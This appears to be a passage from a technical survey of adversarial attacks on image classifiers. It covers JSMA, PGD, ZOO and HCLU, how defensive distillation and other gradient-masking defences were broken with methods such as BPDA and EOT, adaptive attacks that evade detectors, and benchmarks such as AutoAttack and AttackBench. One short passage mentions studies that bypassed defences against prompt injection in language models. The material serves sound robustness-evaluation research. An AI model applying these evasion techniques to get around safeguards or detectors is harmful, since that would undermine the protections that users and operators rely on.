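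The four attacks miss adversarial examples for different reasons. JSMA never undoes a change, and it considers only features that meet its sign conditions. PGD follows the slope of the loss at the current input, but that slope may be zero or lead to a poor local maximum. ZOO has to estimate the slope from the model's outputs, so rounding or noise in them can also defeat it. HCLU can push an input away from all the training data, where the model never becomes confident.

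An attack sometimes fails because of the software that implements it. AttackBench scores an attack's "optimality" by how close its results come to the best achieved by any tested attack. Cinà and colleagues found that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They attribute such differences to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

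### Defensive distillation

Several of JSMA's creators proposed an early defence against it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Defensive distillation uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides the logits before turning them into probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

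1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

Defensive distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced JSMA's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 112 changed features. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The derivatives that JSMA relies on shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the paper presented as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

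The paper's theoretical argument wrongly assumed that the logits stay the same when the temperature rises. Every derivative would then be smaller, and the paper argued that the network would keep this smoothness when T returns to 1. But the network learns logits about 100 times larger, so that its predictions are still confident after the softmax divides the logits by 100. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

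Suppose that distillation turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 200, 100 and 0, and that the attacker's target is the second class. At T = 1, the target's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If raising a pixel closes the gap between the first two logits at a rate of 100, the derivative of the target's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴². JSMA's score is the square of this, about 10⁻⁸³, which is far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵. Every score therefore rounds to zero, and JSMA has no basis for choosing a pixel. But the prediction is no harder to change than before distillation, because the gap and the rate at which the pixel closes it are both 100 times larger.

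JSMA also failed when it used logits, which don't saturate. Carlini and Wagner argue that this version gives irrelevant classes too much weight and that larger logits make the problem worse. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change how JSMA ranks the pixels. Distillation must also have changed how the logits respond to the input.

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with small changes to JSMA. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before applying the softmax, which restored usable derivatives, and scored each pixel by a difference instead of a product. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack, which they had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels.

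Carlini and Wagner's own L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, published a month later, succeeded on every image. With random targets, the average L2 perturbation on distilled networks was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 on ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, so distillation may have helped a little, but far less than JSMA's results had suggested. When they raised the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell rapidly, but the size of their L2 attack's perturbations was almost unrelated to temperature.

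Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler attacks than theirs, including a targeted gradient sign method, could also bypass distillation.

### How defences hide gradients

Chen and colleagues give defensive distillation as a typical example of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined how common gradient masking was among nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on it, and it took three forms.

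Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because part of the model jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, which makes the derivative zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass. They named this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence only cleans up an image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1.

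Defences that randomly change the model or the image on each run produce random gradients, so a gradient from one run may be of little use on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradients from several runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence processes an image through many steps before classifying it, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. With 100 steps, a derivative of 0.5 at each gives a product of about 10⁻³⁰, and a derivative of 2 gives about 10³⁰. The attacker can use BPDA here too, or search over a different set of variables that avoids the long computation.

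The table shows what happened to the seven defences. The datasets and budgets differ, so the accuracies are not comparable with one another.

| Defence | Form of masking | What defeated it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also random | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
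| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The other two defences, PGD adversarial training and a variant of it, did not rely on masking, and the new attacks did not reduce the robustness claimed for either.

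Some of the original evaluations already contained warning signs. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, which should have been the weaker of the two. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The training had used a weak attack, so the model had not learned to resist a strong one.

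Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time with a different method. Their attack, SPSA, estimates slopes by changing all features at once in random directions. It reduced accuracy from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend and from 75% to 0% for a defence that removes noise from images. It did not lower the 47% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

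### When an attack without gradients does better

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a gradient-free attack breaks more images than PGD within the same budget, PGD must have missed some adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues call this "strong evidence for gradient masking", though an evaluator should first rule out a poorly configured PGD attack. They recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since two attacks with the same average success rate can succeed on different images.

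Other results point to the same problem. A single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. A larger budget may make an attack less successful, or an attack may fail on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.

A model can also pass the test. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks usually reached similar losses. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because both attacks may have missed the same adversarial examples.

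A defence called k-winners-take-all shows why the test works. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss has small smooth regions separated by jumps. The gradient gives the slope within one region but no information about the jumps. The defence's developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. They had tested it against PGD with 20 to 40 steps and against transfer attacks, but not against any attack that queried the model directly for its scores or labels.

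In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first attacked a defended model with 400 steps of PGD, which seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations for each estimate. This attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.16%, so adding the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

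ZOO can fail on such a model for the same reason it can fail on a decision tree. Its default step of h = 0.0001 may be smaller than a plateau, in which case the slope it estimates is zero or misleading.

Saturated outputs can also defeat ZOO, because in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of a class whose logit is 110 below the highest rounds to zero. The two queries ZOO uses to estimate a gradient then both return zero for the target class, so the estimate is as uninformative as the gradient from backpropagation.

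Noise is a different problem because a small h magnifies any error in the outputs. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) therefore proposes adding randomness to a model's outputs. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues identified randomised models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. If ZOO does no better than PGD on such a model, the evaluator has learned little about whether the model masks its gradients. Square Attack is often more useful on plateaus because it makes large changes and compares the results without estimating a slope.

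### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, so that an evaluator would not depend on any one of them:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses a straight-line approximation of the boundary between two classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are fixed, so researchers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

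For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original researchers, who had run PGD with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also found a lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences.

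Individual attacks sometimes failed badly. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' network with three other CIFAR-10 defences, by Chan and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues, who created k-winners-take-all. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, with budgets of about 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
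|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Chan | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Square Attack was the weakest attack on the first two models and the strongest on Xiao's. On Atzmon's model, it did far better than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but worse than Auto-PGD with DLR loss, so the gradients were usable once the loss no longer saturated.

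Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack left 93.96% of the images correctly classified, so it overestimated the network's true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. Few models have a verified lower limit like this, and without one, AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

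That limit can be very loose. For k-winners-take-all it was 18.50%, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left an accuracy of only 0.16%. They may have attacked a different network from the one in Xiao's paper, but they used almost the same budget.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how a particular defence works. HCLU is an example because it requires its adversarial examples to have low uncertainty, which a defender would check. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used adaptive attacks against ten detectors that try to recognise and reject adversarial examples, and evaded all of them.

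One of these detectors was an MNIST classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It recognised FGSM and JSMA examples almost perfectly and caught 98.5% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, provided the attacker made them on the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The network had learned to recognise the adversarial examples it was trained to detect, but the attack could still find others that it missed.

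By 2020, most researchers had started to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but they often reused attacks from earlier work. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

One defence was a detector that added random noise to an image and checked how much the logits changed. Attacks that stop just past a class boundary, as Carlini and Wagner's does, produce examples that noise can easily push back across it. PGD moves images further past the boundary but makes the model abnormally confident. The detector could recognise both patterns, and its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues changed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none of their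 examples, although it did flag some ordinary images.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy worked against all 13 defences. This makes evaluations hard to standardise, because the result depends partly on the evaluator's skill and effort. Developers also have little incentive to work hard at breaking their own defence.

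### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual starting point for testing robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the de facto standard, but cites evidence that existing attacks still overestimate the robustness of defences that combine several models.

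Defence papers now often include checks for masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, varies PGD from 1 to 200 steps and the budget from 2/255 to 64/255, and reports each AutoAttack attack separately. Accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, as it should. These checks can expose a broken attack, but an attack designed for the defence is still needed.

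The rounding problem that made defensive distillation seem robust also appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers for voting ballots. Rounding led some of these classifiers to give one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Their gradients were zero, so they seemed robust to white-box attacks until the researchers used a modified DLR loss.

Defences that clean an image before classifying it are also hard to evaluate. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Another, which produced more realistic images, remained much more accurate, and attacks using its true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes evaluations of diffusion-based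 cleaning where the software computed the wrong gradients. It also reports gradient masking under some settings of TRADES, a form of adversarial training, so even adversarially trained models need checking.

Some newer defences target gradient-free attacks, which complicates using these attacks as a diagnostic. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attacks can bypass leading defences that alter a model's scores, and notes that there has been little work on adaptive black-box attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that consistently points such attacks in the wrong direction, so averaging more queries doesn't remove the error as it would random noise. The defence did better than two earlier ones against the stronger of two adaptive attacks, though attackers have had little time to study it.

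Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than most defences. However, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and does not protect against types of perturbation not used in training.

Researchers have found the same weakness in evaluations outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that researchers have tested defences against training-data reconstruction with fixed attacks and mistaken the attacks' failure for privacy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two 2025 studies on language models. Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against 12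 published defences.

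## Which attacks do best on image classifiers?

In tests on image classifiers between 2016 and 2025, variants of PGD usually came close to the best result for L∞ perturbations. Other attacks changed fewer pixels than JSMA, and newer black-box attacks needed far fewer queries than ZOO. The tests differ in how they measure success, and software errors distorted some results.

### Carlini and Wagner's test of JSMA

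In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared their L0 attack with JSMA on undefended networks. Their attack changed fewer features than the softmax and logit versions of JSMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also succeeded on ImageNet, where they could not run JSMA.

This comparison did not hold the attacks to the same limit on computation. Carlini and Wagner's attack is much slower than JSMA. Combey and colleagues later confirmed this in a test on road signs. Carlini and Wagner were also testing their own attack, as most researchers did at the time.

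### DEEPSEC and its critique

Ling and colleagues attempted a broader comparison in 2019 with a platform called DEEPSEC. According to Cinà and colleagues, it tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models. The attacks included JSMA and PGD.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of the attack implementations and one of the defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each. The attacks succeeded much less often than they should have:

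| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66%, in Carlini's version on the same model |
| JSMA, changing up to 10% of features | 76% | 95%, in the CleverHans library |
| Basic iterative method (BIM), ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier work |

The FGSM result is the clearest evidence of an error, because Carlini attacked DEEPSEC's own model. The 100% figures for BIM and PGD come from earlier research, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

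DEEPSEC also reported no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If BIM and PGD varied as much between runs, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points. PGD's 6.8-point lead over BIM could then easily be due to chance.

The tests of defences had a more basic problem, because Ling and colleagues made the adversarial examples on undefended models and then submitted them to the defended ones. They called this a white-box evaluation, but it measured only transfer. One sign of the problem was that an attack on MNIST succeeded less often with an L∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, even though a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

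Some comparisons between attacks used different sets of images. DEEPSEC reported that a single-step attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded 39% of the time against PGD adversarial training, while its iterative version succeeded 16.3% of the time. It calculated the first figure from the 134 examples that fooled the undefended model and the second from all 1,000. The single-step attack therefore fooled the defended model about 52 times and the iterative attack 163 times, which reverses the ranking.

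DEEPSEC then ranked defences by their average performance over all the attacks, which put a weak form of adversarial training ahead of PGD adversarial training. But an attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a defence that stops nine attacks completely and always fails against a tenth offers no protection, even though its average is 90%. Carlini found that Ling and colleagues had also trained the PGD defence incorrectly, using too small a network and 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

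Carlini concluded that readers should disregard DEEPSEC's tables on defences except as measurements of transfer. The tables may understate even that danger, because the attacks were badly implemented. DEEPSEC's results also do not show whether JSMA or PGD is stronger, because with working code both succeed almost every time at these settings, and JSMA's budget limits how many pixels can change while PGD's limits how much each pixel can change.

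### Attacks made from interchangeable parts

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* compares the parts of attacks instead of only comparing complete ones. It divides white-box attacks into six parts, each with several options:

| Part | Options | JSMA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, DLR, or simply the correct class's logit | Correct class's logit | Cross-entropy |
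| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's or none | JSMA's | None |
| Measure of size | L0, L2 or L∞ | L0 | L∞ |
| Random start | Yes or no | No | Yes |
| Tanh method of keeping pixels in range | Yes or no | No | No |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient steps, Adam, Auto-PGD's or FAB's | Plain gradient steps | Plain gradient steps |

Combining these options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known. JSMA and PGD differ in four of the six parts. The study's version of JSMA is modified and untargeted, so the results do not apply exactly to the original attack.

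The first test ran every attack on an MNIST network for up to 1,000 iterations and recorded the budget needed to bring the network's accuracy below 1%. The budgets are on a normalised scale, and each measure of perturbation size has its own ranking of 192 attacks.

| Measure | Best attack's budget | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.10 | JSMA 0.17 (about 30th) |
| L2 | 0.12 | Carlini-Wagner 0.24 (69th); DeepFool and FAB never reached 1% |
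| L∞ | 0.22 | Auto-PGD with DLR 0.24 (17th); BIM 0.28 (40th); Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and PGD 0.29 (48th and 49th) |

If the L0 scale is the share of pixels changed, JSMA needed about 133 pixels and the best attack about 78. These numbers are much higher than the averages in other studies because the budget must be large enough for nearly every image. The best L0 attack used Adam and the DLR loss, with no saliency map. JSMA's saliency map was its main weakness in this ranking, and replacing it with DeepFool's map or removing it almost always helped.

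The results for DeepFool and FAB show the weakness of a 1% threshold. Both attacks sharply reduced accuracy with tiny perturbations but left slightly more than 1% of images correctly classified. The ranking therefore records them as failures, although they were among the strongest L2 attacks over most of the range.

To avoid this problem, the study also compared attacks over the whole range of budgets. It took the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget, which gives a curve for an imaginary attacker who always picks the best attack. It then ranked each attack by the area between its curve and the imaginary attacker's. No single attack was best at every budget.

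### Which parts matter, and when

The researchers used the area measure to compare pairs of options under many conditions, such as a particular dataset or measure of size. Of 1,690 comparisons, 1,536 were statistically significant. Among these:

- Adam won 50% of the 503 comparisons between optimisers, and plain gradient steps won 33%.
- Using no saliency map won 70% of 187 comparisons.
- Random starts won 51 of 83 comparisons.
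- The tanh method lost all 86 of its comparisons.
- Steps designed for L∞ won 79% of 205 comparisons, and in some cases they beat L2 steps even when the study measured perturbations by L2 size.

These percentages count how often an option won, and a win may be small. They also combine seven datasets, only three of which contain images. On Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool's saliency map beat JSMA's in 66% of paired attacks, a modest advantage. The paper is inconsistent about MNIST. It says JSMA's map lowered the attack's L0 ranking, but later recommends that map over DeepFool's for L0 attacks on the same dataset.

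The effect of one option can depend on the others. Random starts, for example, can help an L∞ attack, but an L0 attack has a limited budget of pixels it can change, and adding a random number to every pixel uses up most of that budget before the first step.

The rankings of complete attacks varied greatly between settings. An attack's rank for L0 was a poor guide to its rank for L∞. For L∞, the rankings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were almost the same, but those on CIFAR-10 did not match the rankings on any other dataset. The researchers attribute this to CIFAR-10 having more features.

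They also tested what happens when computing time counts as part of the cost:

cost = perturbation size + θ × time

The researchers raised θ, the weight given to time, in steps from 0 to 2. At θ = 0, only the perturbation matters. On MNIST, the L∞ rankings hardly changed. The L0 rankings changed considerably as soon as time had any weight, and the L2 rankings changed more gradually. The time needed to compute the full Jacobian for a saliency map may explain part of the difference. JSMA's rank therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts time, while PGD's position among L∞ attacks is more stable.

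Adversarial training had an even larger effect. The ten best L2 attacks on the ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat the DLR loss in 96% of pairs against the adversarially trained network, compared with about 51% against the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that an attack works well when it uses the same loss the network was trained with.

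DLR had done better on average in Croce and Hein's tests, partly because some of the models had saturated probabilities. An evaluator who does not know how a model was trained has good reason to try both losses.

### AttackBench and the leading PGD variants

AttackBench also compares each attack with the best result from all the attacks combined, within its limit of 2,000 passes per image. Cinà and colleagues ran it on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. One model for each dataset was undefended, and the rest used defences such as adversarial training and k-winners-take-all.

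The optimality score comes from a curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the combined attacks fool it on every image. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve)

The product ρε₀ is the area under the curve if the attack never succeeds. For a model with 90% accuracy and an ε₀ of 10, this area is 9. If the area under the best curve is 3 and the area under an attack's curve is 4, the attack scores (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%. That perturbation may still be larger than the true minimum, so a high score does not prove that an attack is close to optimal.

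For L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the average scores of the best implementations were:

| Attack | Optimality |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted at several classes | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% |
| BIM | 94.6% |
| PGD | 93.2% |
| PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack | 90.8% |
| FGSM | 62.9% |

PGD is a few points behind its best successors and far ahead of FGSM. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD led with 99.2%. The other attacks in the top five, which did not include plain PGD, were within about two points of that score.

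BIM, which is PGD without the random start, did slightly better than PGD both here and in the MNIST ranking of *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. Random starts may be less useful when the goal is the smallest possible perturbation. The evidence is weak, though, because the implementations may differ in other settings too.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size does not determine how far the input moves. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Adam and momentum appeared only occasionally among the leading attacks, although Adam did well in the earlier study. Because Adam also adapts its steps, both studies suggest that a fixed step size makes attacks less effective.

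The results differed for other measures of perturbation size. For L2, Auto-PGD tied for first place on CIFAR-10, at 92.9%, with DDN, an attack that controls the direction and length of the perturbation separately. The Carlini-Wagner attack, whose objective ZOO uses, did not reach the top five. Most versions of it run 10,000 steps for each value of c, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it, and its result applies only under a tight limit on computation.

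Among L0 attacks, σ-zero scored highest, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. A version of PGD adapted to L0 scored 66.7% and 39.2%. Cinà and colleagues list JSMA but report no results for it, so AttackBench does not show how far JSMA has fallen behind.

### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench also compares versions of PGD from five libraries. The scores below are for L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10:

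| Library | Undefended model | k-winners-take-all | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 76.0% | 91.2% |
| Torchattacks | 88.6% | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 81.7% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 77.4% | 86.6% | 88.2% |

With no limit on the perturbation, every version fooled every model on at least 99.4% of images, so this success rate alone would not have separated the libraries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had the lowest score on the undefended model and the highest on k-winners-take-all, so testing on one model would not have shown which library was generally better.

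A library's ranking can also depend on the measure of perturbation size. AdvLib's PGD had the best average for L∞, but for L2 it averaged about 55%, compared with about 80% for Foolbox's.

Auto-PGD's drop from 90.9% to about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox applies only when the size of an attack is measured by L1, the sum of the changes to all features. Cinà and colleagues omit this from their 2025 summary. Under L∞, the measure researchers most often use with PGD, the score fell less, from 97.5% to 77.5%.

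Cinà and colleagues traced the L1 gap to the number of random starts, which was five in the toolbox and one in the original. With five starts at each budget, the attack used up its allowed passes before it could try the smaller budgets. The toolbox's version may therefore be adequate for an evaluator who tests one budget with no limit on passes.

On ImageNet, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 39.1% for L∞, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's used the DLR loss by default, so two studies that both report using "Auto-PGD" may have run attacks of very different strength.

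Low scores in AttackBench need some caution. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD stopped after one forward pass without computing a gradient. Its success rate was 5.2%, which is probably just the share of images the model already misclassified. By the formula, its optimality should be about zero, but its published L∞ score is 66%. FGSM fooled the model on 99.8% of images and scored lower, at 56.2%. The top-ranked scores do not have this problem because those attacks succeeded on almost every image.

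### Where ZOO stands among black-box attacks

AttackBench tests only attacks that use gradients. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) collects published results for 20 black-box attacks that appeared from 2019 onwards. It describes ZOO as one of the first widely adopted attacks to use a model's scores, but does not include it among the 20. The survey includes no new experiments, so its results still reflect the differences between the original studies.

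Whether results are comparable depends on what each study required of a successful attack: a wrong prediction, a limited number of queries, or a perturbation within a given budget. Square Attack succeeded on 92.2% of images against Inception-v3 with an L2 budget of 5. The survey reports a success rate of 98% in one place and 100% in another for ZO-ADMM, which also works without gradients. But ZO-ADMM's perturbations could be any size, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it is the stronger attack.

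An earlier version of *Back in Black* gives these results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet models with an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| Attack | Model | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 197 |
| ZO-NGD | Inception-v3 | 97% | 582 |
| P-RGF | Inception-v3 | 97.3% | 812 |
| PPBA | Inception-v3 | 67.9% | 1,026 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 |
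| P-RGF | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 388 |
| PPBA | ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 481 |
| TREMBA | ResNet-34 | 100% | 27 |
| P-RGF | ResNet-34 | 100% | 328 |

Square Attack did best on both models where the survey has results for it. TREMBA used the fewest queries, but on a different model and with help from a surrogate. Its query count also leaves out the work of preparing that surrogate.

The survey's classification is not entirely reliable. It records Square Attack as having no query limit, although Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped it after 10,000 queries. If other studies set lower limits, their attacks would fail more often for that reason alone. A lower limit could explain some of PPBA's failures, but not why Square Attack needed fewer queries on average.

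ZO-NGD is the attack in the table most similar to ZOO. Both use the gap between log probabilities, but ZO-NGD estimates its gradient by querying the model along random directions. It uses the same queries to estimate how the model's probabilities respond to changes in the input. On Inception-v3, it needed 582 queries, far fewer than ZOO's untargeted attack, though ZOO also used queries to make the perturbation smaller.

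RayS, a 2020 attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, succeeded on 98.9% of images against Inception-v3 with an average of 748 queries. Transfer attacks were less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the best one in the survey succeeded on 74% of images when any wrong class counted, but on only 22.3% when the attacker chose the target class.

The survey also covers CornerSearch, a black-box attack that, like JSMA, tries to change as few pixels as possible. It sets each pixel in turn to its extreme values, records the effect on the model's scores, and then combines the most effective changes. On a greyscale MNIST image, the first stage takes 1,568 queries, two for each of the 784 pixels. CornerSearch measures the effect of a large change directly, whereas JSMA predicts it from a derivative. CornerSearch succeeded on more than 97% of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

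### Why HCLU is missing

None of these comparisons tests all four attacks. DEEPSEC and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* include JSMA and PGD. AttackBench has results for only one of the four, PGD, and *Back in Black* treats ZOO as a predecessor of the attacks it covers. None of them includes HCLU.

HCLU is hard to test on image benchmarks mainly because it attacks Gaussian process classifiers. Grosse and colleagues used 750 training examples. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the classifier's table of kernel values would have 2.5 billion entries, and inverting it would take about 300,000 times as much computation. Researchers can approximate a Gaussian process to reduce the computation, but the benchmarks use neural networks, which HCLU was not designed to attack directly.

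HCLU would also do badly under AttackBench's scoring, which gives no credit for confident errors. A fair test would require every attack to reach the same confidence and uncertainty, but most image classifiers don't estimate uncertainty separately.

A researcher could compare all four attacks on a small Gaussian process that separates two digits, since versions of JSMA, PGD and HCLU already exist for such models and ZOO needs only the class probabilities. The result would be weak evidence about large neural networks, given how much the rankings changed between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

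## Which attacks do best on network traffic and other tabular data?

In tabular data, each row is an example and each column is a feature. A small change to a row can produce values that no real person, file or network connection could have, whereas an image is still an image whatever brightness an attacker gives a pixel. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers and described the limits an attacker faces. Some features can't change at all, such as a patient's blood group. Others accept only certain values, such as whole numbers for an age, or 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no field. Features may also depend on one another, as when a total debt has to equal the sum of a mortgage and a credit card debt.

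Categories cause particular trouble because developers usually turn each one into several columns, one for each option. A network protocol might be (1, 0, 0) for TCP, (0, 1, 0) for UDP and (0, 0, 1) for ICMP. PGD with a budget of 0.1 could change the first of these to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't represent any protocol. The 2021 review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* reports that FGSM puts such values into network data, and that JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack have the same flaw.

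An attack can just as easily break fixed relations between features. A connection that carries 1,000 bytes in 2 seconds has a rate of 500 bytes per second. If an attack raises the byte count to 1,100 and lowers the rate to 450, the values are inconsistent, because 1,100 bytes in 2 seconds is 550 bytes per second.

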